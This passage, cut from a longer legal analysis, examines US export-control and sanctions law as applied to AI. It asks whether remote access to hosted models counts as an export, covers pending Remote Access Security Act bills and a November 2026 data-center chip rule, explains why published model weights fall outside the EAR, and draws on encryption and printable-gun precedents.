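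One way would be to combine the second and third arguments. BIS could send a developer a letter requiring a license to export working exploit code, or technology for developing it, to foreign users. If the developer's safeguards let through answers containing either, it would have to fix the safeguards or cut off the users who might receive those answers. This would have a stronger legal basis, because the answers do cross the border. It would also let the developer comply by improving its safeguards, much as Anthropic trained a new classifier before restoring Fable 5.

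BIS might also be able to add remote use to its definition of an export by regulation. ECRA defines exports to "include" shipments and releases, which arguably means the list is not exhaustive. BIS has not tried this, and a company could challenge such a broad addition in court as exceeding the statute.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Members of Congress have mostly acted as if current law does not cover remote access. On January 12, 2026, five months before Lutnick's letter, the House passed the *Remote Access Security Act* by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby's bill-tracking page of the same name. In the debate, recorded in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), the sponsor, Mike Lawler, said physical export controls "do not apply to remote access of items". Gabe Amo, who led for the Democrats, said US laws did not "explicitly" cover it.

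Rozenshtein treats the vote as evidence that remote use is not already an export, because the House would not have needed the bill if it were. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt. Amo's use of the word "explicitly" is consistent with that purpose. The House's view in 2026 is also weak evidence of what Congress meant when it passed ECRA in 2018.

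Under the House bill, Commerce could regulate a foreign person's remote access to any item within ECRA's jurisdiction if it determined that using the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The bill covers access through any network connection, including the internet, from anywhere other than the item's location. Unpublished weights would be covered if they count as technology or software. The bill would therefore give Commerce much of the authority it lacked in June. That authority would extend to foreigners inside the United States, such as the French engineer in San Francisco, who is outside the Oregon data center that holds the weights.

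The speakers focused on rented chips. Bill Huizenga summed up the idea as "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either". Michael Baumgartner, a cosponsor, told the House that the bill covered people and companies from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but the text before the House had no such limit. His description matches a narrower *Remote Access Security Act* (2025) that four senators from both parties had introduced in December.

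The Senate bill covers only items on the Commerce Control List. It applies to governments, companies and people from those four countries who access the items from outside the United States through "infrastructure as a service", which means renting basic computing resources to run one's own software. A chatbot would not ordinarily qualify because it is a finished application, and model weights are not covered because they are no longer on the list. Commerce would have to find that use of the item had already "demonstrated" a risk, and its power would expire after ten years.

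The two bills would treat the same users very differently:

| Who wants access | House bill | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|
| The translator in Toronto, using a chatbot in Oregon | Commerce could regulate it | Not covered |
| The French engineer in San Francisco, using the same chatbot | Commerce could regulate it | Not covered |
| A company in Shanghai, using the same chatbot | Commerce could regulate it | Probably not covered |
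| A company in Shanghai, renting listed chips in Virginia | Commerce could regulate it | Commerce could regulate it |

Neither bill would require a license by itself. Commerce would first have to make the finding about risk and then issue a control, and would have to keep Congress informed of planned regulations.

The Senate referred the House bill to its Banking Committee. The advocacy group FDD Action was still urging passage on June 25 in its statement *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026). If the bill does not become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

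After Lutnick's letter, some lawmakers still described remote computing as a gap in export controls. On June 26, two House members introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to Commerce. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) reports the sponsors as saying that foreign customers could still rent chips that export controls barred them from buying. On the same day, Commerce was easing an order that treated use of a hosted model as already needing a license.

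### The data-center control of November 2026

In the November 2026 rule that rescinded the diffusion rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulated remote computing without calling it an export. Section 744.24 requires a license to send advanced chips to a data center if the sender knows that the center will provide a significant volume of computing to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. BIS calls this "a logical extension" of existing controls, under which those companies already needed a license to receive the chips themselves.

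Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a score that combines a chip's speed with the number of bits it handles in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, scores roughly 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. BIS adds up the computing across data centers that are linked and operate as one, so an operator cannot stay below the threshold by splitting a customer's work between them.

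The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. If a data center in Singapore starts serving a Chinese company above the threshold, the operator needs a license even though no chip has moved. BIS can require one because a change of end use counts as an in-country transfer. Data centers that were already serving such companies have 90 days from November 19, 2026 to get a license, or they "face future export restrictions".

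The license requirement applies to the export or transfer of the chip. The Chinese company's use of the chip over the internet is a reason for the requirement, but it is not itself the export. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) makes the same distinction in its announcement, describing remote computing as a way to *circumvent* existing restrictions on technology. This suggests that BIS did not regard every remote user as already violating them. Its position on earlier data centers that gave such companies remote access is less clear. Morrison Foerster says that BIS made "significant but contestable assertions" about their legal status.

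This method could work for some hosted models. A developer that copies its weights to a data center in Singapore has exported them, so BIS could require a license for that copy and bar the developer from serving particular customers as a condition of the license. It would not work for a model that runs in Oregon, because neither the chips nor the weights have gone abroad. For the same reason, section 744.24 does not stop a Chinese company from renting American chips in Virginia.

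Section 744.24 may occasionally affect a hosted model anyway. It covers "indirect" access to computing, and BIS said it was concerned with running advanced models as well as training them. BIS also exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those online retailers use to suggest products, and that exemption would have been unnecessary if only training counted. A chatbot provider that served a large Chinese company from Singapore might therefore use enough computing on that customer's behalf to need a license for the chips, though ordinary use of the same chatbot would not require one.

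### Could the government use sanctions instead?

Sanctions law covers services much more directly than export law does. The Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers most US sanctions, largely under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). IEEPA lets the president regulate many kinds of transactions involving foreigners after declaring a national emergency. In its 2009 opinion, BIS warned the company that it might need an OFAC license to serve some customers, even though its service was outside the EAR.

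Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* gives the example of a user in Iran who runs an American program in the cloud. By BIS's reasoning, the provider has not exported the software, but under OFAC's rules it has exported a service to Iran and violated sanctions. OFAC's Russia sanctions also cover some cloud services, according to the Harvard Law Review.

Commerce could cite these rules as proof that access can count as an export. But OFAC restricts services under IEEPA, while BIS acts under ECRA, so a broad reading of "transaction" in IEEPA does not determine what "release" means under ECRA.

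The president could try to bar foreign access to a model under IEEPA itself. The closest declared emergency seems to be the one in Executive Order 13873, issued in 2019, which concerns foreign adversaries exploiting weaknesses in American information technology. The Harvard Law Review argues that this order fits poorly because it was written for imports and requires officials to determine which countries or people are adversaries. It would be strange to name Canada or Norway as an adversary. Legion's argument that a model's answers are exempt "informational materials" would also be stronger here, because the exemption, known as the Berman Amendment, is part of IEEPA.

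OFAC also has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter that BIS used to act within hours on a Friday evening. The president could declare a new emergency over dangerous AI models and order restrictions under it. But he would have to do so publicly and identify an unusual and extraordinary threat that came largely from abroad. In the Fable 5 case, the reported threat was a flaw in an American company's safeguards.

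## Why do published weights fall outside export control?

Published technology and software are not subject to the EAR as BIS has written them, no matter how capable the model is or who downloads it. Control-list entries, end-use controls and is-informed letters apply only to items that are subject to the EAR. If Anthropic had posted the weights of Fable 5 on a public website before June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter therefore could not have required a license to export them.

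### The text of the exclusion

Section 734.3 of the Export Administration Regulations applies the regulations to almost everything in the United States, and everything of US origin abroad, but paragraph (b) makes exceptions. In the text on the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) website, paragraph (b)(3) excludes information and software that are published, result from fundamental research, are taught in a university catalog course, or appear in published patents. It also excludes some system descriptions and telemetry data. BIS adds in section 734.2 that items outside its jurisdiction are "not affected by these regulations".

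An exclusion goes further than a license exception because it has no conditions on the destination, the user or the use. If the American company in the earlier example publishes its weights, the Chinese military-intelligence bureau can download them, even though the company would need a license to supply them to the bureau directly.

BIS cannot control open weights just by adding them to its list. The 4E091 entry said that it did not cover published weights, but section 734.3 would have excluded them anyway. BIS would have to narrow that exclusion, as it has done for some encryption software and firearm files.

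Section 734.7 defines "published". As eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, from the government's online edition of its regulations, gives the test, unclassified technology or software counts as published once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Five examples follow:

1. subscriptions open to anyone who wants to obtain or buy the information
2. libraries and other collections open to the public
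3. unlimited distribution at a conference, trade show or similar event that the interested public can generally attend
4. public dissemination in any form, including posting on websites open to the public
5. sending a manuscript, dataset, algorithm or "other representation of knowledge" to certain recipients, with the intention that it will become public if accepted for publication or presentation

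The words "such as" introduce the list, so other ways of reaching the public count too. Open weights normally fall under the fourth example.

The fifth is the only one that counts information as published before the public can see it. The recipients can be co-authors, editors, reviewers, researchers doing fundamental research, or organizers of open conferences, and they can be foreign. Under the older wording, BIS's official questions and answers, *15 C.F.R. Supplement No. 1 to Part 734*, similarly said that researchers did not need a license to send a paper to a foreign journal for review. A researcher in Boston could probably also send a weights file to her co-author in Beijing along with their manuscript, if they intended to release both on acceptance. The fifth item doesn't mention weights, but it covers a "computer-readable dataset", and a file of learned numbers is at least close to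 that.

The dispute over how to classify weights doesn't affect whether published weights fall outside the EAR. The exclusion for published material covers both technology and software, and weights that are neither are outside the EAR anyway.

### Research that someone means to publish

A model exists for weeks or months before its developer releases it. For part of that period, researchers can rely on section 734.8 in the 2024 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations, which excludes technology and software from export control if they arise from fundamental research and the researchers intend to publish them. Fundamental research means work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly, and for which they have accepted no proprietary or national security restrictions.

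If a Chinese doctoral student at an American university helps train a model that her group plans to release, giving her a copy of the weights is not a deemed export, because the weights are not subject to the EAR even before the release. This would remain true if BIS put weights back on its control list.

The exclusion covers what the research produces but not everything used in it. If a company lends the group the unpublished weights of a closed model to study, those weights remain subject to the EAR, and giving the student a copy is probably a deemed export to China.

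The group can also lose the exclusion by changing its plans. If it decides to keep the new model private, perhaps to start a company, the weights become subject to the EAR "once a decision is made" to restrict them. That wording suggests that the group acted lawfully when it shared earlier copies. Any later transfer would have to comply with the EAR.

Some kinds of review before publication don't make the weights subject to the EAR. A university may delay release briefly to protect patent rights, and a sponsor may check that the results don't reveal confidential information it supplied. But if a sponsor could block the release because the model turned out to be valuable, that would be a restriction, and the weights would be subject to the EAR until the sponsor lifted it.

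Section 734.8 isn't limited to universities, so a company training an open model might try to rely on it too. But research counts as intended for publication only to the extent that the researchers are free to publish it without restriction, and a company's engineers usually need their executives' approval. If the executives will decide whether to release the model only after seeing how well it performs, the company should probably treat the weights as subject to the EAR until the release.

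### Forms, licenses and previews

Some developers will want to know who is downloading their weights. Requiring a name and an email address should not stop the weights from counting as published if everyone who registers gets access. Section 734.7 accepts paid subscriptions, and a publisher needs at least that much information to sell one. If the developer reviews each request and rejects some, the weights are available only to the people it approves, which is hard to call availability to the public.

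A form that automatically refuses users in Iran and a few other countries falls between these cases. Everyone else can download the file, and someone in France could send it on to Iran. The definition refers to restrictions on *further* dissemination, which supports treating the weights as published. But the fourth example refers to "unlimited distribution", and a site that refuses users from whole countries limits distribution. A developer that blocks those countries out of caution about sanctions may therefore slightly weaken its argument that the EAR don't apply.

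The weights' license can also matter. WilmerHale said that 4E091 would exclude many open-weight models "depending on the terms of their license", without saying which terms would prevent the exclusion. The definition seems to distinguish using the model from passing it on. A license that bars military use, or requires the largest companies to ask for permission, restricts what people do with the weights but does not stop them from giving copies to others who accept the same terms.

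It is less clear that weights count as published if the license lets anyone download them but forbids sharing copies. On the plain words of section 734.7, that is a restriction on further dissemination. The developer could reply that the section gives libraries as an example of publication, even though copyright stops readers from reprinting most books in a public library. The comparison is imperfect because a reader can pass on what a book says without copying its text, whereas the information in a weights file is the numbers themselves, so forbidding copies forbids passing on the information. On the other hand, anyone the downloader might have sent a copy to can get one from the developer's site. A court could go either way, and a developer could avoid the uncertainty by allowing redistribution.

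A preview for selected partners is not publication, even if the developer has announced a date for the open release. The partners are not the public, and they have usually promised not to share the file. The fifth example covers submissions for publication or presentation, not commercial trials. Until the release, the developer has to treat each copy it sends abroad as an ordinary export. At present that is a small burden, since unlisted weights need no license for most customers. Under a control like 4E091, a developer could have needed a license to send a preview to a bank in Brazil, but not to send the same weights after the open release.

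Opening a hosted model to everyone, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, does not publish its weights, because users cannot download them.

### Leaked weights and partial releases

Section 734.7 does not specify who must make the information available. If a thief copied a closed model and posted its weights on a public site without conditions, then under a literal reading the weights would be available to the public and no longer subject to the EAR. The developer itself could then send them to China without a license.

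BIS would have good reasons to resist that reading. It would let a thief remove an item from control by committing a crime, and it would weaken General Prohibition 10, the ban on dealing in illegally exported items, because the ban would stop applying once the weights had spread widely enough. BIS could argue that the developer's copyright and trade-secret rights still restrict dissemination of the weights, or that "made available" implies authority to release them.

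Neither argument fits the text easily. A library book can be under copyright and still count as published, and the drafters did not require the owner's consent. The word "unclassified" does exclude leaks of classified weights, which would not count as published even if everyone had a copy. This suggests the drafters considered secrecy and chose to make an exception only for classified information. The literal reading is also more practical, because otherwise a student abroad who forwarded a widely available file could unknowingly reexport a controlled item.

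Publishing stolen weights does not make the theft lawful. If taking them out of the country required a license, the thief violated the EAR before posting them. A company that illegally sends its model to a prohibited buyer likewise remains liable if it later publishes the model.

Developers often release weights without the training code or data. People disagree about whether such a model is open source, but the EAR exclusion doesn't depend on the answer. It covers whatever the developer has published, and anything kept private stays subject to the regulations. If an engineer in California emails the private training code to a colleague in Seoul, she is exporting unpublished software, though she will rarely need a license. If a company publishes a detailed paper about a model but keeps the weights private, only the paper falls outside the EAR.

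### Is the upload itself an export?

A developer in California starts uploading a new model's weights, which are still private, to a site whose servers are in Frankfurt. Since the definition covers information that "has been made available", someone could argue that the upload exports unpublished technology to Germany, and that the exclusion begins only when the page goes live. On this view, every open release through a foreign server starts with an export, and BIS could block it by requiring a license for unpublished weights.

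The better reading is that uploading the weights is itself publication. The fourth example lists posting on a public website as a way to make information available, and it would be odd for the regulations to exclude everyone who later copies the file but not the person who posted it. BIS seems to have understood the exclusion this way in 2025. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, the preamble to BIS's diffusion rule refers to allowing open weights "to be published without a license".

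Model weights can count as published before anyone downloads them, because the test in Section 734.7 is whether the public can get the information. A library book likewise counts as published even if no one ever borrows it.

The order of events matters more if the developer prepares the release in advance. Suppose she uploads the weights to a private page on a German server on Monday and makes the page public on Thursday. The weights are unpublished until Thursday, so by uploading them on Monday she has exported them. She could avoid this by using an American server or by encrypting the file and keeping the key.

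An is-informed letter that arrived on Wednesday would apply to the weights, because they would still be subject to the EAR. It could stop her from sending them to a particular foreign company. On the better reading, it could not stop her from opening the page, because publishing is not itself an export. The government would have a strong incentive to argue otherwise, since by Friday it would be too late. A court would probably also have to consider free speech, although *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) points out that it is unclear whether weights count as speech.

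### One model from training to fine-tuning

The American company and the German manufacturer from the earlier example can serve again. The company trains a model and sends a copy to the manufacturer. It later posts the weights on a public website under a license that lets anyone use and share them. Both companies then fine-tune the public version on their own data and keep the results private. Under the rules in force since November 2026, the EAR apply as follows, assuming that weights count as technology or software:

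| Stage | Subject to the EAR? | Does it need a license? |
|---|---|---|
| The company keeps the weights on its servers in California | Yes, as EAR99 | No, though giving a foreign employee a copy is a deemed export |
| It sends a copy to Germany | Yes, and sending it is an export | No, unless the company knows of a prohibited use or user |
| It posts the weights for anyone to download | No | No |
| It fine-tunes the public model and keeps the new weights | Yes, as EAR99 | Only if it exports them for a prohibited use or to a prohibited user |
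| The manufacturer fine-tunes the public model in Germany and keeps the new weights | No | No |

The open release also changes the status of the copy the manufacturer already had. Before the release, sending that copy from Germany to another country was a reexport of a US-origin item. Afterward, the manufacturer holds the same information as everyone else, and the EAR no longer restrict what it does with the file, though its contract with the American company might.

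Fine-tuning produces weights that nobody has published, so the company's new version is subject to the EAR even though it differs only slightly from a file anyone can download. Some methods of fine-tuning leave the original weights unchanged and train a small additional set, called an adapter, which the program combines with them when it runs. A customer abroad could then download the original model, and the company would only have to send the adapter. The EAR would apply to the adapter but not to the much larger original file.

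The manufacturer's version is outside the EAR because a German company made it in Germany. The EAR can cover foreign technology that contains enough controlled American technology, but the public model is no longer controlled, so it does not count toward that amount. The rule that covered some foreign-made weights because of the chips used to train them ended with the diffusion rule. However, everything located in the United States is subject to the EAR. If the manufacturer stored its new weights unencrypted on a server in Virginia, downloading them to Munich would be an export under American law.

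### BIS's reasons for leaving open weights alone

The exclusion for published information is much older than open-weight models, but in the diffusion rule BIS also gave a separate reason for not controlling them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* quotes the rule's preamble, in which BIS found that the economic and social benefits of open release "currently outweigh the risks posed by those models". The word "currently" left room for BIS to decide differently later.

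The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) describes the benefits of advanced AI in terms that fit closed models better than open ones. Early in the preamble, it says that advanced AI could improve healthcare, education and access to food "in the hands of validated entities operating under secure conditions". Anyone can download an open model and run it anywhere, so its developer cannot guarantee that users are validated or that they operate under secure conditions. The dangers that BIS lists apply at least as much to open models as to closed ones. They include helping people without expert training to develop weapons of mass destruction, supporting offensive cyber operations and making mass surveillance easier.

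The case for open models has to rest on other benefits. The August 2026 Tech Policy Press article *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* names two: they promote competition, and businesses can more easily adapt them to specialized uses.

The exclusion lets people copy weights that are already public, and it also lets developers publish weights without first getting a license. The first permission is much easier to defend. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, notes that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and the government would have little hope of regaining that control by licensing later copies. Requiring a license for the initial publication could work much better, because the requirement would apply before the weights had spread. BIS's weighing of benefits against risks concerns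 this second permission.

BIS had recent advice from another Commerce Department agency. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on internet policy, published a report recommending that the government monitor advanced models with widely available weights but not restrict them for the time being. Officials would collect evidence about the models' capabilities, risks and benefits, compare it with thresholds they had set, and change the policy if the risks became significant enough.

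The NTIA wanted to track, among other things, the gap in capabilities between open and closed models. A narrow gap strengthens the case for restricting open models, since they are nearly as capable as the best closed ones. But it also weakens the case for controlling closed models, because an adversary denied one could soon download something nearly as good. So Epoch AI's estimate of the gap in cyber capabilities does not settle the policy, even though it is the kind of evidence the NTIA had in mind.

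In August 2026 the White House finalized a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models before release. It did not plan to publish the framework, but according to a leaked detail in Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*, the framework does not cover open-weight models. Tech Policy Press argues that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but that they should still be subject to requirements to reduce risk. That seems right for pre-release testing, which does not require a ban and matters more for an open model because the developer can't withdraw it if something goes wrong.

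### What Americans still may not do

Published weights are not subject to the EAR, but the regulations still limit whom US persons may help use them. eCFR's *§ 744.6 Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"* requires a US person to get a license to support certain weapons programs or foreign military intelligence. US persons include citizens, permanent residents, American companies and anyone in the United States.

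The weapons part covers nuclear explosives, missiles, chemical and biological weapons, and plants that make certain ingredients for chemical weapons. The list of countries differs for each, and the ban on helping to make chemical or biological weapons applies worldwide. The intelligence part covers China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, Venezuela and the countries under the strictest US controls, such as Iran.

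"Support" expressly includes sending items that are not subject to the EAR from one foreign country to another, or transferring them within one, if the person knows they are for a prohibited purpose. It also includes performing "any contract, service, or employment" that the person knows may assist that purpose. An American therefore needs a license to send a Chinese military-intelligence bureau an open model downloaded in Singapore, or to take a job fine-tuning the model for the bureau.

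Section 744.6's controls on helping Chinese chip factories do not cover published information or the results of fundamental research. But BIS states that this exclusion does not limit the section's separate bans on supporting weapons programs and military intelligence, so the regulation does not exempt published information from those bans.

The clauses on sending items have an odd gap. They cover shipments between or within foreign countries but not shipments from the United States, presumably because the drafters assumed that anything leaving the country would be subject to the EAR. Those clauses don't clearly cover an American who emails a published model from California to the bureau. The broad clause on services would cover him if he did it for a customer, and relying on the gap would be unwise.

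Posting a powerful model for everyone does not naturally count as support for a foreign intelligence agency, and if it did, the ban on support would override much of the exclusion for published information. The developer can still be fairly sure that some such agency will download the model, which may be enough for knowledge as BIS defines it. BIS also has some room to try to restrict a release, because it can notify a person that a particular activity needs a license if it *could* involve support. That power fits a consulting contract much better than a public release.

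BIS usually refuses permission for the activities that section 744.6 covers. It denies an application if the activity would make a material contribution to a weapons program, and presumes denial if the activity would support military intelligence.

In *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024), the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed extending the restriction to cover help for certain military users, military production and intelligence services more generally, but in August 2026 the text of section 744.6 still covered only military intelligence and the weapons programs. An American who helps a Chinese army unit use an open model to plan fuel deliveries may therefore need no license under this section, as long as the work is not connected to either.

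Putting a company on the Entity List has even less effect on published models. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (July 2026), Uren thought the Trump administration was certain to add some Chinese technology companies to the list. Those companies could still download American open weights, because the license requirement for listed companies covers only items subject to the EAR, and published weights are not. Americans could also still download a listed company's models, because the list restricts only what people send to a company.

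Sanctions apply separately from export controls. Under section 734.6, a finding that an item is outside the EAR does not affect other agencies' rules, and the Treasury Department can restrict dealings with a person regardless of the item. An American consultant who installs an open model for a sanctioned Russian bank and trains its staff has provided a service to a sanctioned customer, even though anyone can freely download the weights. The exemption for informational materials might protect the public posting of the weights, but it would be much harder to apply to paid work for the bank.

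## Has the US controlled published code before, and could it do so for weights?

In the 1990s, an American who posted strong encryption source code on the internet needed an export license, even if bookshops sold the same code in print. The government later took a similar approach to files that tell a 3D printer how to make a gun. Section 734.7 of the EAR generally excludes published material from the regulations, but it still has exceptions for both, though the encryption exception now covers very little. The exclusion is itself a regulation, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could try to add a third exception for model weights.

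### A book and a floppy disk

Encryption software scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The State Department used to treat this software as a munition and require a license to export it, because foreign governments and criminals could use it to hide messages from American intelligence. The arms rules exempted information in the public domain, but the government argued that the exemption did not cover encryption software.

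Phil Karn, a network engineer, tested that position in 1994. He asked the State Department about *Applied Cryptography*, a book by Bruce Schneier that prints the source code of several ciphers, and the department answered that the book was outside its jurisdiction. Karn then asked about a floppy disk containing the same code. The department classified the disk as a defense article and rejected two appeals, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996).

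Karn sued and lost. Judge Charles Richey held that Congress had barred courts from reviewing whether an item belonged on the munitions list. He assumed the code was protected speech, but upheld the control because the government was concerned with what the disk could do, not with the ideas in it. Karn had argued that the control was pointless, since foreigners could already get the code from the book or the internet. Richey refused to weigh that argument, seeing it as a disagreement with the president's foreign policy. He also thought it rational to treat the disk differently from the book, because Karn conceded that typing or scanning the printed code took more time and effort.

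The appeal produced no ruling on free speech. President Clinton moved control of non-military encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department in late 1996, and the D.C. Circuit sent the case back in *Philip R. Karn, Jr. v. U.S. Department of State* (1997) for the lower court to consider the new rules. Karn let the case end as moot in 2000, after Commerce had relaxed the rules. He writes in *The Applied Cryptography Case* (2000) that for practical purposes he got everything he wanted.

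### Bernstein and Junger

Daniel Bernstein's dispute with the government was broader because it included an academic paper. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he devised an encryption method called Snuffle. He wanted to publish the paper, the source code, and instructions in English for programming the method. The State Department told him he needed a license to export any of the three, according to the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999).

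Bernstein sued in 1995, and after the transfer to Commerce he also challenged the EAR. Under Commerce's special rules for encryption software, the EAR covered source code in electronic form but not the same code in print. Commerce also widened the definition of "export", for encryption software alone, to include posting it on the internet where foreigners could get access.

In May 1999 a divided panel of the Ninth Circuit ruled for Bernstein. The majority held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations, and that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional restraint on publication. Officials could refuse a license whenever they judged an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide, but the limit no longer applied if they referred the application to the president, and no court could review a refusal.

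In September 1999 the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, according to its order in *Bernstein v. United States Department Of Justice* (1999). That rehearing never took place. Commerce relaxed its rules, the case went back to the trial court, and at a hearing in 2002 a government lawyer said that officials did not want researchers emailing them every time they changed an algorithm. The judge relied on such assurances to dismiss the case without deciding whether the new rules were constitutional, according to *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003). Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, is not quite right to call this ending a settlement, but he is right that other courts have continued to cite the withdrawn opinion although it has no legal force.

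Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website to show students how computers work. In 1997 Commerce told him that four of his five programs needed a license. It let him export a printed chapter of his textbook containing encryption code, but an electronic copy would have needed a license if it included controlled software. The trial court held that the code was not expressive enough for First Amendment protection. In *Peter D. Junger v. William Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit reversed that holding and sent the case back for reconsideration under Commerce's new rules. It did not strike down the control, and it said that national security could outweigh the interest in free exchange of code. Junger then settled "rather than risking our victory", he said in a comment reproduced in LinuxSecurity's *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed*.

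The US government controlled published code for years. No appellate ruling that the controls were unlawful remains in force, but the government never got a final ruling upholding them because it changed the rules first.

### From licensing to an email

The White House announced a new encryption policy on September 16, 1999, two weeks before the Ninth Circuit withdrew the *Bernstein* opinion. *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), a rule from the Bureau of Export Administration (now BIS), let people post public source code without prior review if they emailed the agency the code's web address or a copy by the time of posting. Later users of the code did not have to send a notice.

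Any control on public files faces the same problem: a person who posts code for everyone knows that someone in an embargoed country may download it. If that knowledge had counted against publishers, permission to publish would have been of little use. The agency's 2000 rule therefore also said that posting alone would not establish "knowledge" of a prohibited export or trigger the duty to ask questions about the customer.

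The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) kept loosening the control for two decades. Its *Export Administration Regulations Implementation of Wassenaar Arrangement 2019 Plenary Decisions* (2021) ended the email requirement except for "non-standard cryptography", which roughly means secret or homemade methods that no standards body has approved.

The remaining control on published code is in section 734.7(b), which is awkwardly drafted. In the eCFR text, published encryption software classified under ECCN 5D002 stays subject to the EAR unless it is publicly available object code whose source code meets the conditions in section 742.15(b). Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 742.15 Encryption items*, publicly available source code is not subject to the EAR, as long as anyone publishing non-standard cryptography sends the notice, although section 734.7(b) read alone would seem to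 cover it.

If a programmer posts a messaging program that uses a standard cipher, along with its source code, both are outside the EAR. If she posts only the compiled program and keeps the source private, the program remains subject to the EAR while it is classified under 5D002. She may still not need a license, because license exceptions cover most encryption products, and many mass-market programs move to a different ECCN that the exception does not mention.

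Section 742.15 also states the government's 1996 rationale for the control. BIS regulates encryption software because of its "functional capacity to encrypt information", not because of any ideas it may convey. The government would almost certainly justify a control on weights the same way, and the rationale fits weights better than source code because hardly anyone reads weights.

### Files for printing guns

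In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas group founded by Cody Wilson, posted files for the Liberator, a mostly plastic single-shot pistol that people could make on a 3D printer. Within days the State Department wrote that the files might be technical data under the arms rules, and told the group to treat them as controlled until officials decided. Defense Distributed took them down and asked for a decision. The department took about two years to confirm that the files were controlled, and by then the group had sued.

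A federal judge in Austin declined to block the State Department while the case went on, and in September 2016 the Fifth Circuit upheld that decision by two votes to one. The majority compared the harm on each side without deciding whether the control violated the First Amendment. If Defense Distributed won a temporary order and later lost the case, the files would stay online for good, whereas a delay in publishing them would end if the group won. The dissenting judge thought the restriction was probably an unconstitutional restraint on speech. Courts could apply the majority's reasoning to weights almost unchanged, because nobody can recall a released model either.

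The government was winning the case, but it then signed a settlement in June 2018. The State Department agreed to let Defense Distributed publish the files and to pay nearly $40,000 of its legal costs. The files went back online on July 27. Washington and several other states sued three days later, and on July 31 a federal judge in Seattle, Robert Lasnik, ordered the department to suspend its permission. In November 2019 he set the permission aside because the department had not given Congress the required notice or adequately explained why it no longer considered the files dangerous.

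Meanwhile, the administration was moving most non-military guns from the State Department's control list to Commerce's. *Control of Firearms, Guns*, a 2018 proposed rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), described how Commerce would control them. The proposal made no special provision for printable guns, so once Commerce took over, anyone who posted the files could have relied on the ordinary exclusion for published material. After commenters objected, BIS added section 734.7(c) to the final rule of January 2020.

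Another group of states sued, and on March 6, 2020, a second judge in Seattle blocked the transfer for the gun files, which stayed under the State Department. The Ninth Circuit lifted that injunction in April 2021, holding that Congress had barred this kind of review of both the State Department's decision and Commerce's companion rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles* (2021) announced that jurisdiction had passed to Commerce.

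Section 734.7(c) is narrow. It keeps software or technology subject to the EAR if it meets all of these conditions:

- it is for producing a firearm, or a frame or receiver, under one of four listed ECCNs
- someone makes it available by posting it on the internet in an electronic format
- it is ready for insertion into a 3D printer, a computer-controlled machine tool or similar equipment that will make the part

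A gunsmith's printed manual is still published material outside the EAR, just as Schneier's book was outside the arms rules. It is less clear whether the exception applies to a design file that someone has to convert before a printer can use it.

### What would an exception for weights have to say?

BIS could draft a paragraph (d), modeled on the gun exception, that keeps published weights subject to the EAR if they fall under a listed ECCN and someone posts them in a form ready for a computer to load. The format condition would be harder to evade than it was with encryption. People got around the control on electronic source code by printing it, but printing a model with 70 billion weights would take 14 million pages at 5,000 numbers a page.

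That sentence would not be enough by itself, because BIS would also need a control-list entry for paragraph (d) to refer to, and 4E091 no longer exists. A new entry could again define the covered models by the number of operations used in training, or it could define them by dangerous abilities that officials had measured. To exempt small models, BIS would have to set the threshold in the entry, because a developer cannot tell from the word "weights" whether its model is covered.

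The exclusion for fundamental research in section 734.8 would need a matching change. Otherwise a university group that trained a powerful model and meant to publish it could argue that the weights were still outside the EAR under that section, even if section 734.7 no longer excluded them. BIS's predecessor faced the same problem in 2000 and amended the cross-references in both sections.

BIS would probably also have to define posting weights online as an export. In the 1990s Commerce wrote a special definition of export for encryption that covered internet posting, with an exception for sites that took steps to keep foreigners out. A developer could comply with a similar rule for weights by checking its users' citizenship or residence, but the model would then no longer be open in the usual sense.

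Copies and derivatives are harder to handle. Everything located in the United States is subject to the EAR unless an exclusion applies, so a carelessly drafted exception would cover a Chinese company's open model as soon as someone stored it on an American server. It might also cover the model that the German manufacturer fine-tuned in Munich from a public American one. That model is outside the EAR today partly because the public model doesn't count as controlled American content. BIS could avoid most of these problems by regulating only the original developer's first release, as it did when it asked for notice of only the first export of encryption source code.

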